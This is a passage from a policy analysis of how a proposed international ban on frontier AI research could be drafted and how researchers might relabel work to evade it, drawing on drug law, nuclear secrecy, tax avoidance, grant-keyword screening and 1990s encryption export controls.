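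Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines the substances it covers by their effect alone. It bans supplying, for human consumption, any substance that can alter a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs that the older Misuse of Drugs Act already controls, along with health care and research activities. The Act therefore works like an allowlist for intoxicants, and it covers drugs that no chemist has made yet.

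Prosecutors still have to prove that the substance is psychoactive. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) describes how a forensic laboratory matches the seized drug to a reference sample, and government scientists can then supply results from tests on that compound. If nobody has tested it, the police have to commission tests first. Defendants have argued that nitrous oxide (laughing gas) was a medicine, that it wasn't psychoactive, and that the tests did not show synthetic cannabinoids to be psychoactive. The courts rejected all three arguments.

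The review found that 332 retailers had stopped selling new psychoactive substances and that use had fallen considerably among adults, mainly those aged 16 to 24. Street dealers took over much of the trade, and use in prisons stayed high or rose. The review found no sign that the Act had harmed any exempt activity. But the review covered only about two years and had no comparison group, since the ban applied to the whole country.

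New substances also kept appearing, though the evidence is a small number of samples. One explanation in the review is that the Misuse of Drugs Act carries heavier penalties than the 2016 Act, so manufacturers still gain by inventing drugs the older law doesn't list. Another is that they design drugs for a world market, so they also need to evade other countries' lists.

An AI law could copy the way the two British Acts work together. The milder Act makes it illegal to supply a new drug from the start, and officials can move the drug to the stricter Act's list once they have studied its harms, as they did with 29 drugs in June 2017. The two Acts can also conflict. In December 2016, the government's advisers recommended temporary orders against several drugs under the stricter Act, but the minister refused because the orders would have removed the offence of possessing those drugs in prison.

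The AI equivalent would be a rule that controls any method that improves general models until officials have studied it. The rule would need a reliable test for such improvement, which small experiments can't always provide. The exemptions would also be harder to write, because nobody has a short list of harmless training methods that are as easy to identify as coffee.

### Nuclear information that is born secret

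The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts nuclear information by default, even for people who have never worked for the government. Restricted Data, as the act calls it, includes data on generating nuclear power. Lawyers call it "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it until officials release it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which Scher and colleagues also cite, has the opposite default, so an inventor is free to publish unless an agency imposes a secrecy order on the patent application. The nuclear law therefore relies on inventors to recognize that their work is restricted, a task the 1951 law leaves to officials.

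Closing a whole field also stops work that governments want. In 1954 Congress wanted a civilian nuclear industry, so it had to rewrite the nuclear law to let officials share some Restricted Data with private companies.

The magazine *The Progressive* tested the rule in 1979, when it tried to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist. Morland had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, but the government argued that his article was still Restricted Data. In March, a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication. He reasoned that wrongly restricting the magazine's freedom to publish would be less serious than wrongly allowing an article that could contribute to nuclear war. In September, while the appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much the same information. The government dropped the case,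 and the magazine published the article in November.

A judge who accepted MIRI's view of the danger could apply that reasoning to nearly any training method. The outcome of the case is less encouraging for MIRI, because the injunction lasted only until someone else published similar material, and far more people can invent a training method than can figure out how a hydrogen bomb works. In 1946, governments employed most of the people who understood nuclear weapons, while most knowledge of AI is already public. An AI version of the law would probably have to apply only to methods invented after a certain date, and courts would have to establish when someone first had an idea.

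### When a catch-all is too vague to enforce

American courts strike down a criminal law as too vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets the authorities enforce it arbitrarily. The appeals court in McFadden's case rejected the claim that the phrase "substantially similar" was too vague, and the Supreme Court observed that requiring proof of knowledge makes vagueness less of a problem.

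Eight days after the McFadden decision, in *Johnson v. United States*, the Supreme Court struck down a catch-all clause in a law that lengthened sentences for people with three previous convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. The law listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives as violent felonies, then added any other crime that presented a "serious potential risk" of physical injury. To apply the clause, judges had to imagine an ordinary instance of the crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and decide whether that was dangerous enough. The court had tried to interpret the clause in four earlier cases. It said it had no objection to terms like "substantial risk" when juries apply them to what a defendant actually did.

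A national law that copied the agreement's test of whether research would "materially advance toward ASI" would be closer to the clause in *Johnson*. Nobody has built an ASI, so a jury would have to imagine the route to one and guess how far a new optimizer had moved the field along it. A law against methods that "dramatically reduce" the compute needed for training would be safer, especially if drafters replaced "dramatically" with a percentage, because experts can measure the reduction.

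Courts also tend to read general words at the end of a list as covering only things that resemble the named ones. A ban on "architectures, optimizers and other methods" might therefore not cover a new way of filtering text.

A clause based on effect also raises the problem of proving knowledge. If prosecutors must prove that a scientist knew how much compute her idea would save, she can legally make the discovery and commits an offence only if she then continues the work or publishes it. Drafters could instead criminalise taking an unreasonable risk of finding such a method, but that might cover anyone who works on efficiency.

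Even a clause that never leads to a conviction can change what people do. Most British websites selling new psychoactive substances removed them or closed before the 2016 Act took effect. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to want to obey the law and keep their jobs. A vague ban would therefore probably stop cautious university groups, including many doing harmless work, before it stopped a determined laboratory with good lawyers.

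### One new method under each design

Suppose a company that forecasts electricity demand finds a better way to choose the starting values of a network's parameters. Developers usually choose these values at random, but the company calculates them from the training data, and its networks then reach the same error with 60% less compute. One of its engineers tries the method on a small language model, using 10^20 FLOP, and gets the same saving. A laboratory then wants to use the method in a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP. This is below MIRI's cap, but if the saving holds, the run would achieve what used to take 5 × 10^23 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the cap.

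The ban list in this table covers architectures, optimizers and data curation. The effect clause covers any method known to cut a language model's training compute by at least half. Under the rule in the last row, all new training methods are born secret.

| Design | Electricity forecasting | Small language-model test | Publishing the test | Large run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban list alone | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
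| Ban list and similarity clause | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Ban list and purpose clause | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Ban list and effect clause | Allowed | Allowed until the result is known | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Allowlist above 10^22 FLOP | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden until approved |
| Closed by default | Allowed in private | Allowed in private | Forbidden until approved | Depends on who may share the method |

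The similarity clause probably doesn't cover the formula for starting values, because the formula does not resemble an optimizer in design, even though both save compute. The purpose clause stops the laboratory, but the engineer could say that she was just curious. The effect clause stops her from publishing the language-model test, but by then the company may already have published its forecasting results, and any reader could try the formula on text.

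Combining the allowlist with the effect clause works better than either alone. The allowlist would let inspectors keep the formula out of the large run without proving anything about its effect, and the effect clause would cover publication and further development, which the allowlist doesn't. For this method, the ban list adds nothing to that combination, though it would still be useful for telling ordinary researchers in plain words what to avoid.

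MIRI's agreement is roughly a combination of this kind. It would probably permit the forecasting work as application-specific research, and its allowlist would block the large run. It would restrict the engineer's test only if officials considered a 60% saving dramatic. If the company had already published its formula, any group with sixteen H100s could use it without telling anyone and do in one week of training what used to take two and a half weeks.

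## How researchers redescribe work when a label becomes costly

The electricity company in the last example found its method while trying to forecast demand. A language-model laboratory could have paid a forecasting group to do the same study, published the same formula, and waited for readers to try it on text. The two papers might be identical, so a topic list would allow or ban both, although only the laboratory set out to get around the ban.

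### Four kinds of relabelling

Suppose a law forbids inventing new optimizers for neural networks. A laboratory with an idea for one could relabel the project in four ways.

| Kind of relabelling | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|
| New words | Calls the optimizer an "adaptive solver" and changes nothing else |
| New purpose | Says the aim is to cut the electricity use of data centers |
| New dataset or setting | Develops the optimizer on rainfall records instead of text |
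| Small change of substance | Builds the same improvement into the network's architecture, which the law doesn't mention |

Moving an improvement from the optimizer to the architecture can be easy. Under the simplest training rule, each step moves a parameter w by the step size times the slope of the error. If a laboratory wants w to move four times as far, it could change the rule, which would arguably be a new optimizer. Or it could replace w with 2v throughout the network and train v by the old rule. Any change in v moves w twice as far, so the slope for v is twice the slope for w. v therefore takes a step twice as long as w would have taken, and w, which is 2v, moves four times as far. The two programs train the same model in the same steps, but the second has an ordinary optimizer and a slightly unusual architecture.

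All four can also be honest. A statistician may call a training method "stochastic approximation" because her field has used that name since the 1950s. A company may really want lower electricity bills, even though a method that lowers them will often make frontier models cheaper too. A weather service uses rainfall records because it forecasts rain. A laboratory that switches from studying optimizers to studying architectures may simply be obeying the law.

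Renaming the work is the clearest case of evasion if the scientist already had an ordinary name for it and dropped that name because of the ban. Giving the work a new purpose is evasion if nobody would have funded the project for that purpose alone. Whether a new dataset or a change of substance counts as evasion depends on how much the work still helps frontier models. If an optimizer developed on rainfall data turns out not to work on text, the ban has succeeded, even if the researchers hoped the optimizer would transfer.

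Outsiders usually see only the final description. To recognize relabelling, they would have to know what the scientist would have done or written without the law.

### Creative compliance

In *When compliance is not the solution but the problem*, McBarnet (2001) uses the term "creative compliance" for obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. She studied it in tax and, with Christopher Whelan, in company accounting, mostly by interviewing lawyers, accountants and regulators.

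Her main example is the "orphan subsidiary". British law in 1985 required a company to include another firm's debts in its accounts if it owned more than half of that firm's equity or controlled who sat on its board. A company that wanted to hide some debts could set up a firm, take half the shares and give its bank the other half. Each would appoint half the directors, but the directors the company appointed would have two votes each. The company thus controlled every decision without meeting either test. This was a change of substance, because the firm had the ownership structure its lawyers described.

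According to McBarnet, people who practise creative compliance look for gaps, exemptions and rigid definitions. MIRI's agreement has all three: a gap for better ways to use finished models, an exemption for application-specific research, and a rigid threshold of 10^22 FLOP, below which nobody has to report a training run.

Creative compliance also takes money or expertise, which usually means hiring lawyers. Lawyers help even if the scheme fails, because someone who openly argued that it was legal is less likely to be accused of fraud.

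### AI under other names

Scientists have often relabelled their work, and AI researchers did so when their field fell out of favour. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's science funders that AI research had not produced the promised results, and support there shrank. A second slump followed in the late 1980s, when the market collapsed for expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) and the special computers that ran them. In these periods, many researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and said they worked on pattern recognition, informatics, knowledge-based systems or machine learning. When the British government started funding the field again in 1983, it called the subject "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

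The evidence that researchers renamed AI work to protect it during funding slumps is mostly people's recollections, which don't show whether the work changed along with the name. Some of the new names were also more accurate than "artificial intelligence". Machine learning was a distinct set of methods with its own journal from 1986, so a researcher who used that name might have been hiding a link to AI from funders or just being precise. The slumps certainly changed more than vocabulary, because some projects ended and some people left.

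The Mansfield Amendment, an American law of 1969, barred the Defense Department from funding research that had no direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Much of the country's computer science depended on the department's money, so officials and scientists had to find military justifications for basic research. Congress loosened the wording a year later, but by the usual account the department's research agency moved towards projects with visible applications during the 1970s. The amendment therefore seems to have first changed how research was justified on paper, and later changed some of the research itself.

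### Removing the words that attract attention

Better evidence comes from disputes over American research grants. In 2003, members of Congress questioned several grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, mostly for studies of sexual behaviour. A congressional aide then sent the agency a much longer list naming 157 lead scientists. The NIH reviewed every grant on it and cancelled none.

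Kempner (2008) surveyed the scientists three years later for *The Chilling Effect*. About half, 82 people, replied. Of these, 51% had removed "red flag" words from later grant applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 7% had reframed their studies in less sensitive ways. One of them stopped studying single people with minority sexual preferences and studied married heterosexual couples instead, which changed the setting enough to make it different work. And 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them.

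Three times as many scientists reworded their applications as abandoned a study, although these are self-reports, and the people most affected may have been the most likely to answer. The scientists said that NIH staff often recommended the new wording. Officials who run a list of prohibited AI topics might also suggest new wording, especially if they think a project is harmless.

The best-known example of rewording comes from climate science and is harder to interpret. GBH's *Climate Scientists Watch Their Words, Hoping To Stave Off Funding Cuts* (2017) describes an analysis of National Science Foundation (NSF) grants from the first year of the Trump administration, in which fewer summaries used the term "climate change" and slightly more used "environmental change" or "extreme weather". The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, puts the fall at 40% but objects that the number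 had dropped just as sharply between 2010 and 2012, under President Obama. It also disputes the rise in the alternative terms. If it is right about the earlier drop, we can't conclude from the 2017 figures alone that scientists were hiding anything.

Managers, rather than scientists, started some of the rewording. Inside Climate News' *Energy Dept. Asks Scientists to Remove ‘Climate Change’ from Grant Proposal* also describes emails in which Agriculture Department managers coached staff to write "weather extremes" instead of "climate change."

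The number fell again after Trump returned to office. Government Executive's *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals* (2026) republished a count by the environmental news site Grist, which found the term in 889 NSF grants in 2023 and 148 in 2025. The article calls this a 77% fall, but the two counts give 83%. Grist attributes part of the fall to the NSF approving fewer climate grants, so the count mixes work that stopped with work that continued under a different description. Ethan Roberts, describing the mood at the Agriculture Department's research division, gave an example of such a change in description. Instead of writing that certain conditions cause a disease, a scientist writes that the disease does certain things under those conditions, though the experiment could be the same.

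### The keyword screens of 2025

In March 2025, the NIH told its staff to look for language about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) in the grants they managed. If a project did not support DEI activities but its description contained such language, staff were to ask for a new version without it. This left records in which descriptions of the same projects can be compared before and after the change.

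*Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared successive summaries of 5,461 continuing projects whose earlier summaries had contained at least one sensitive term. A year later, 39.7% of the summaries contained none, compared with 0.08% in the previous year. Whoever made the edits paid attention to meaning, because harmless phrases such as "a minority of cells" were nearly always kept.

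Two reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had stopped naming a racial or ethnic group, to see whether more than the wording had changed. In 49 projects, the edit had changed a stated aim or another part of the study that concerned the group. In 20, it had changed only the wording. The reviewers also judged 10 comparison projects, and they disagreed on 36 of the 80 pairs of summaries, so a third person had to decide those. An official who saw only the new summary would have found it much harder to tell whether the study had changed.

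Scientists can rewrite a project's stated aim without changing the research, so Xie and colleagues also checked records of clinical trials, which the NIH screen did not cover. Among active trials whose summaries had dropped a group's name, 4.5% had stopped early by September 2026, compared with 2.5% of those whose summaries were unchanged. That difference could easily be chance. Trials with the changed summaries were more likely to drop the group from their rules on who could take part (15.6% against 4.8%), but those percentages represent only seven and five trials, respectively. Some of the research probably changed, and much of it probably continued under a new description.

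The new wording also distorted the government's own statistics. The NIH uses software to sort grants into categories by their text. Among projects whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group, only 15.7% stayed in the minority health category, compared with 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries, though all of them still had their funding. An AI regulator who used similar software might conclude that the ban was working when researchers had only stopped using the word "optimizer" in new papers.

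Rewording does less to protect a project if officials object to its subject. In the records, officials at some point terminated 46.7% of grants naming sexual and gender minorities, compared with 4.8% of all grants, though they may have reinstated most of the terminated grants. The gap remained large after the team adjusted for the number of sensitive terms in each summary.

The dates in studies like these need careful interpretation. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* describes an analysis of 17,701 NIH grants in which diversity language dropped most sharply between October and November 2024. Scientists can't have been responding to the new rules, which came months later. One possible explanation is that someone revised the summaries later, since Xie and colleagues found changes in 22.8% of the flagged summaries for grants issued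 before the new president took office.

The screens also seem to have influenced people they did not apply to. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) examined 28,081 economics papers released before journal review. After newspapers published a list of flagged words in early 2025, the share of papers using one of them in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by about 2.5 percentage points at universities that rely heavily on federal money, relative to other American universities. About 11% of all the papers used a flagged word this way. The fall persisted when the researchers left out papers that acknowledged federal funding.

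About half of the fall came from papers whose main question was one of the three topics. Economists may have changed subjects, or they may have kept their subjects and dropped every flagged word, which would look the same in this count. Rohner and colleagues could distinguish the two for the environment, because the list covered little of that topic's vocabulary. The flagged words became rarer while the share of papers about the environment barely changed, which suggests rewording. All of these estimates are imprecise, and the main one shrinks by more than half when the team classifies economists only by their own university and not also by their co-authors' universities.

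If economists with no federal grant avoid certain words, many AI researchers whose work is legal would avoid the word "optimizer" under a ban. An unusual name for a method would then be weak evidence that its inventor was breaking the law.

### What a criminal ban would change

The scientists in these cases risked losing a grant, and in 2003 nobody lost one. Rewording an application took little effort and protected their funding. Under a criminal ban, the same edit could be used as evidence at a trial. Employers would have a reason to refuse the project, and a colleague who knew its real purpose could report it. A ban might therefore stop researchers who would only reword their applications under a funding rule.

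MIRI expects the ban to stop nearly all frontier AI research. Scher informally estimates that total effort would fall to about 1–10% of its level before the agreement. He reasons that the work would be illegal and probably stigmatised, that investors would withdraw, and that people and companies usually obey prohibitions, partly because they fear getting caught. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

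Relabelling matters most for its effect on the risk of getting caught. Scher cites the criminologist Daniel Nagin, whose reviews of deterrence research conclude that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does. A life sentence might therefore deter few people from banned work they could plausibly describe as weather forecasting.

A rough calculation shows how much relabeled research could weaken a ban. Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year before the ban, and the logarithm of that yearly factor is proportional to research effort. If the ban cut effort to 10% of its earlier level, efficiency would grow by a factor of 3^0.1, or about 1.12, each year, and triple in ten years. If another 20% of the earlier effort continued under other labels, the yearly factor would be 3^0.3, or about 1.39, and efficiency would grow 27-fold in ten years.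 The 20% is an invented figure. Assuming proportionality may also make the ban look too effective, because the remaining researchers would presumably work on the best ideas first.

Heavy penalties could also change how people relabel their work. Changing only the words is risky if an old email or a former colleague can reveal the original name. A laboratory with good lawyers would be safer if it actually moved to rainfall data or rebuilt the method as an architecture, because its description would then be true. A ban might therefore remove the crudest relabelling and leave the kinds that are hardest to challenge in court.

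### Judging substance over form

Tax courts have dealt with accurate but misleading descriptions for about a century. In 1928, Evelyn Gregory wanted to take shares out of a company she owned without paying dividend tax. She created a second company, had the first one transfer the shares to it, and dissolved it six days later. The second company had done no other business. Each step matched the tax code's definition of a reorganization, which would have lowered her bill. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court ruled that she owed the full tax because this was not the kind of reorganization Congress had meant. Her motive did not decide the case, since the court accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax.

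Congress wrote a version of the economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax, and the taxpayer had a substantial purpose other than saving tax. Australia's general anti-avoidance rule lets officials disregard some schemes that comply with every specific provision.

Such principles are harder to evade than a list, but McBarnet found that people design schemes around them too. In the early 1980s, British judges rejected a scheme in which a series of loans and sales cancelled one another out, leaving only a loss on paper. They remarked that it had no business purpose and was "all over by lunch". Later planners gave their schemes a business purpose, recorded it carefully in the minutes, and spread the steps over more time. After Parliament replaced the narrow definition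 behind the orphan subsidiary with a test of who actually exercised control, companies set up joint ventures with equal ownership and claimed that neither partner had control.

Officials can also be reluctant to use broad powers. A British panel could reject company accounts that followed the rules but gave a false picture. By 2001, after ten years of work, it had never used this power against creative compliance. McBarnet suggests that the panel feared losing in court and that its own chairman thought the powers were draconian. She concludes that better drafting won't be enough as long as people see the law as something to outwit. Fewer people might see a research ban that way if many AI researchers came to share the drafters' fears, but the companies with the most to lose would still have good reason to hire lawyers to find ways around it.

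The "substance" of a research project could mean at least three things. It could be the method's effect, so that an optimizer counts as frontier research if it works on language models, whatever data its inventors used. It could be what the group did, such as the size of its experiments and the contents of its code. Or it could depend on whether the project would make sense without the forbidden benefit, as in the 2010 tax test.

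A laboratory might develop a language-model optimizer on rainfall records and publish it as a forecasting method. A test of effect would cover this project, but also an honest weather service that invented the same optimizer. The tax-style test would spare the weather service, because better forecasts would justify its costs. The laboratory might fail that test if it had no customers for forecasts, or had trained networks far larger than forecasting requires. But it could prepare as tax planners did, by signing up a few customers and keeping careful minutes.

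The comparison with tax also fails in a more basic way, because frontier laboratories can still use the optimizer from a genuine forecasting project that officials allow. When a court allows a genuine reorganization, the government loses only the revenue that Congress had decided to give up. Courts may also be unwilling to stretch a test of substance very far in a criminal case. Gregory only had to pay more tax, whereas a scientist whose project complied with every entry on the list could go to prison because a judge thought it was really something else.

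## How 1990s encryption export controls were circumvented

In the 1990s, American programmers could go to prison for sending encryption software abroad without a licence. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of bits, can read it, and the US government did not want the foreigners it spied on to have ciphers it couldn't break. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, recount that after academics took up cryptography in the 1970s, the government first sought the same "born secret" power over their research that it claimed over nuclear data. It got only a voluntary scheme for showing papers to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, but had more success controlling exports.

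### What the rules covered

Until the end of 1996, the State Department kept encryption software on the US Munitions List, along with tanks and body armour. The entry covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information" (Judge Richey, *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, 1996). Companies needed a licence for each sale and had to name the final customer, which was hard for anyone who sold through dealers.

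Officials had no good way to make the entry narrower. They tried to separate military ciphers from civilian ones by strength, but Diffie and Landau point out that a cipher strong enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also strong enough for a top-secret message.

The entry was about secrecy, so it left out authentication, which means checking who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Authentication often relies on a one-way hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number from which nobody can recover the text. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, thought the distinction between secrecy and authentication was absurd, because a hash function can be turned into a cipher. The sender hashes the secret key together with the message so far, which produces an unpredictable number, and adds that number to the next part of the message to scramble it.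 A recipient with the same key can calculate the same number and subtract it.

Bernstein wrote a program called Snuffle to show that a freely exportable hash function could be turned into a cipher. Judge Fletcher notes in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that the code Bernstein submitted to the State Department took up less than four pages and left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything until someone added one. The department still classed the code as a munition, even though people could freely export the hash function. A list of prohibited AI research would have a similar problem whenever someone could assemble a restricted method from unrestricted parts.

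From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export weak encryption. A deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security allowed this for two of RSA's secret algorithms, with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. A personal computer of the time could try all the 40-bit keys in about a month. Even so, the deal was a concession by the NSA. Its equipment had a fraction of a second to check whether a message should be recorded, and Diffie and Landau think that weak encryption on a few percent of the world's traffic would have seriously hampered that selection.

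The rules exempted a book of encryption code but not the same code on a disk, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) confirmed. The bureau reserved the option of controlling print that a computer could easily scan, but by then people had already exported code in that form.

### PGP and the grand jury

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and released it in the United States in 1991. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, explains that he hurried to release it before a Senate bill could pass. The bill contained a resolution that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read messages, and he feared that publishing software like his would soon be illegal. The resolution failed, and PGP spread around the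 world. Programmers in many countries worked on later versions, and by 1994 very little of his original code remained.

PGP used much longer keys than the export rules allowed, and prosecutors began a criminal investigation of how it had got abroad. The investigation lasted three years and ended in 1996, according to the Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, while Diffie and Landau mention more than a year of grand jury proceedings in San Jose. Prosecutors brought no charges and gave no explanation for ending the case.

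Zimmermann thought that the investigation had made PGP more popular, and it also frightened people. When he thanked contributors in his 1994 preface, he left out Hal Finney, who lived in the United States, within reach of prosecutors. But according to the *pgp-faq*, a guide for users, the developers of an international version called 2.6.3i started from American source code that someone had exported illegally.

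### Six thousand pages of source code

In 1995, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could scan easily. Zimmermann expected the government to find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. The foreword warned that the book might not be exportable, but international distributors sold it anyway. In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, Hortmann (1995) describes how he reconstructed PGP 2.6.1 from the book at the University of Bremen. The government never challenged the book, and Diffie and Landau suggest that its publication helped end the case against Zimmermann.

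The largest operation of this kind began in June 1997, when PGP's makers published version 5.0 as 12 volumes containing 6,000 pages of code. Activists bought a set and took it to Norway to scan. In *Re*, a message to a mailing list, Green (1997) asked for proofreaders outside the United States. Each would get 100 pages and use a small program to process the error-correcting codes printed on them. About 80 people helped, according to *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997), and by mid-August they had a working program.

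The work was tedious but took little of each volunteer's time. With better software for the next version, volunteers could correct 100 pages in half an hour to four hours. At that rate, 6,000 pages would take 30 to 240 hours, or at most three hours for each of 80 people. In February 1999, Max Inux (1999), in *[Announcement] PGP 6.0.2 source is availabile !* relayed news that volunteers had scanned another version.

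Muffett, in *The PGPi scanning project*, argues that the 1997 project was essential to today's worldwide access to strong encryption. That seems too generous, because The Irish Times found that version 5 of PGP was already on a Dutch server while the scanning was still under way, presumably after an illegal export. The project mainly gave people abroad a legally exported copy, about two months after the book containing the source code came out.

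### One book and one disk

Philip Karn tested the print exemption by asking officials about the same code in print and on disk. On February 12, 1994, he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code in its fifth part. He used the commodity jurisdiction procedure, which determines which department controls an item. The State Department replied on March 2 that it did not control the book. A week later he asked about a disk containing the code from part five, and officials told him it was a munition.

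Karn lost two appeals within the department. In its final refusal, the U.S. Department of State (1995) argued that it controlled the disk because the software could encrypt messages, not because the disk contained information. Karn sued, but Richey ruled against him in March 1996. Congress had barred courts from reviewing what belonged on the Munitions List, so only the constitutional claims remained. Richey assumed that the code was speech, but found that the government was restricting it because of what the code could do rather than the ideas it expressed. The restriction therefore only had to serve an important interest without limiting speech more than necessary.

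Karn pointed out that people abroad could already get these ciphers from the book or the internet. Richey considered this a disagreement with the president's foreign policy and refused to examine it. He also found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, since Karn admitted that using the code from the book took more time and effort. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the rules had changed, but Richey's ruling still shows how little evidence a judge may demand when officials invoke national security.

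### Encryption added abroad

American developers could also remove the encryption from a program, export the rest and let foreign programmers add encryption back. Diffie and Landau use the example of an operating system. This was far easier when the source code was public, because the foreign programmers could see how the rest of the program worked. Commercial products usually came without source code.

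Another option was to write the encryption outside the United States from the start. The 1996 rule forbade Americans to give foreigners technical assistance with controlled encryption, but it didn't stop foreigners who needed no help. Diffie and Landau argue that the policy assumed a finished product from an identifiable company, and broke down when loose groups of programmers around the world began producing software together.

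AI researchers could divide their work similarly. A laboratory could publish a training program with an ordinary optimizer in a replaceable module, and a group in a country outside the agreement could write a better optimizer. MIRI's ban on assisting prohibited research would cover a planned collaboration, but it would be harder to apply if the two groups had never been in contact.

### Code as speech

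Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle as a paper, source code and instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, then exempted the paper after he sued. He won in the district court, where in 1997 Judge Patel found that the export rules were aimed at an entire field of applied scientific research and discourse, as a list of banned research topics arguably is too.

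In May 1999, two of the three judges on an appeals panel agreed with her. Fletcher wrote for the majority that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs, so it counts as speech even though a computer can also use it. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint. Such a restraint generally needs a short deadline and quick access to a court, and the export rules provided neither. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. They could also refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision.

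Judge Nelson, who dissented, regarded source code as mainly a tool. Most people who obtained encryption code wanted to protect their messages and had no interest in reading it, and the rules did not cover printed scientific articles. He thought Bernstein might still have a claim about his own academic work, but could not have the rules struck down for everyone.

Fletcher's holding was narrow. She left open whether object code, the version a computer runs, counts as speech. The government also hadn't argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country. Such a danger can justify a prior restraint, and was the basis of the injunction in the *Progressive* case. But in a remark relevant to research bans, she distinguished controls on encryption products from attempts to stop "the flow of scientific ideas", which she thought would strike at the heart of the First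 Amendment.

Her opinion is not binding precedent, because the court withdrew it later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* reports that the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and that the court sent the case back to Patel's court in April 2000. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, and the litigation continued until 2003.

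Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials had told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook, but that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software. In April 2000, a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code (Martin, 2000). Chief Judge Martin wrote that what the code can do still matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it, and that the government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction will reduce it directly and materially. He accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new rules.

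Both cases were about sharing code, so they don't settle whether a government may forbid research itself. Fletcher had no doubt that licensing mathematical equations would raise the same constitutional problem. An optimizer is mostly a formula, so a ban on publishing a new one would come closest to what she objected to. Someone who wanted to run a large training experiment would have a weaker case, because the experiment uses chips and electricity to produce a working system, and a court could treat running it as conduct the government may regulate. Scientists could reply that they need experiments to find out what to write, but neither opinion addresses that argument.

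Congress could fix the procedural faults by adding clear criteria, a deadline and a right to appeal to a court. A national law that copied MIRI's Article VIII, which has no such criteria, would be vulnerable.

### How the controls ended

In November 1996, President Clinton ordered civilian encryption moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control, and the new rule took effect on December 30. The staff who handled the licences moved too, so many people expected little to change. For two years, companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop key recovery, which lets officials with legal authority read messages without the user's knowledge. Companies had to renew this permission every six months by showing progress. Clinton also declared that the controls would apply even when foreigners could buy similar products elsewhere.

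In September 1998, the government stopped requiring companies to have key recovery plans for 56-bit products and let them send encryption of any strength to their own foreign subsidiaries, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*. Diffie and Landau write that customers wanted 128-bit keys by then.

The main change came on January 14, 2000, with the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). Companies could now sell encryption with any key length to private customers in most countries after a single technical review, and could usually start 30 days after applying. Programmers could post freely usable source code online if they notified the bureau by email. Most sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, except for widely available retail products, and embargoes on seven countries continued. A rule in the Federal Register (2002) relaxed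 controls on mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits.

| Key length | Time for a 1992 personal computer to try every key | When most companies could export it without promising key recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About a month | 1992 |
| 56 bits | About 5,500 years | 1998 |
| 128 bits | About 2.6 × 10^25 years | 2000 |

Commercial pressure explains the timing of the controls' end better than circumvention alone. PGP had been circulating abroad since the early 1990s, and scanning had worked since 1995, yet companies still couldn't export strong encryption freely until 2000. Meanwhile, the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and electronic commerce needed encryption. In 1999, a bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees and was headed for the House floor when the administration announced it would change the rules itself. Vice President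 Al Gore, who made the announcement, was running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley.

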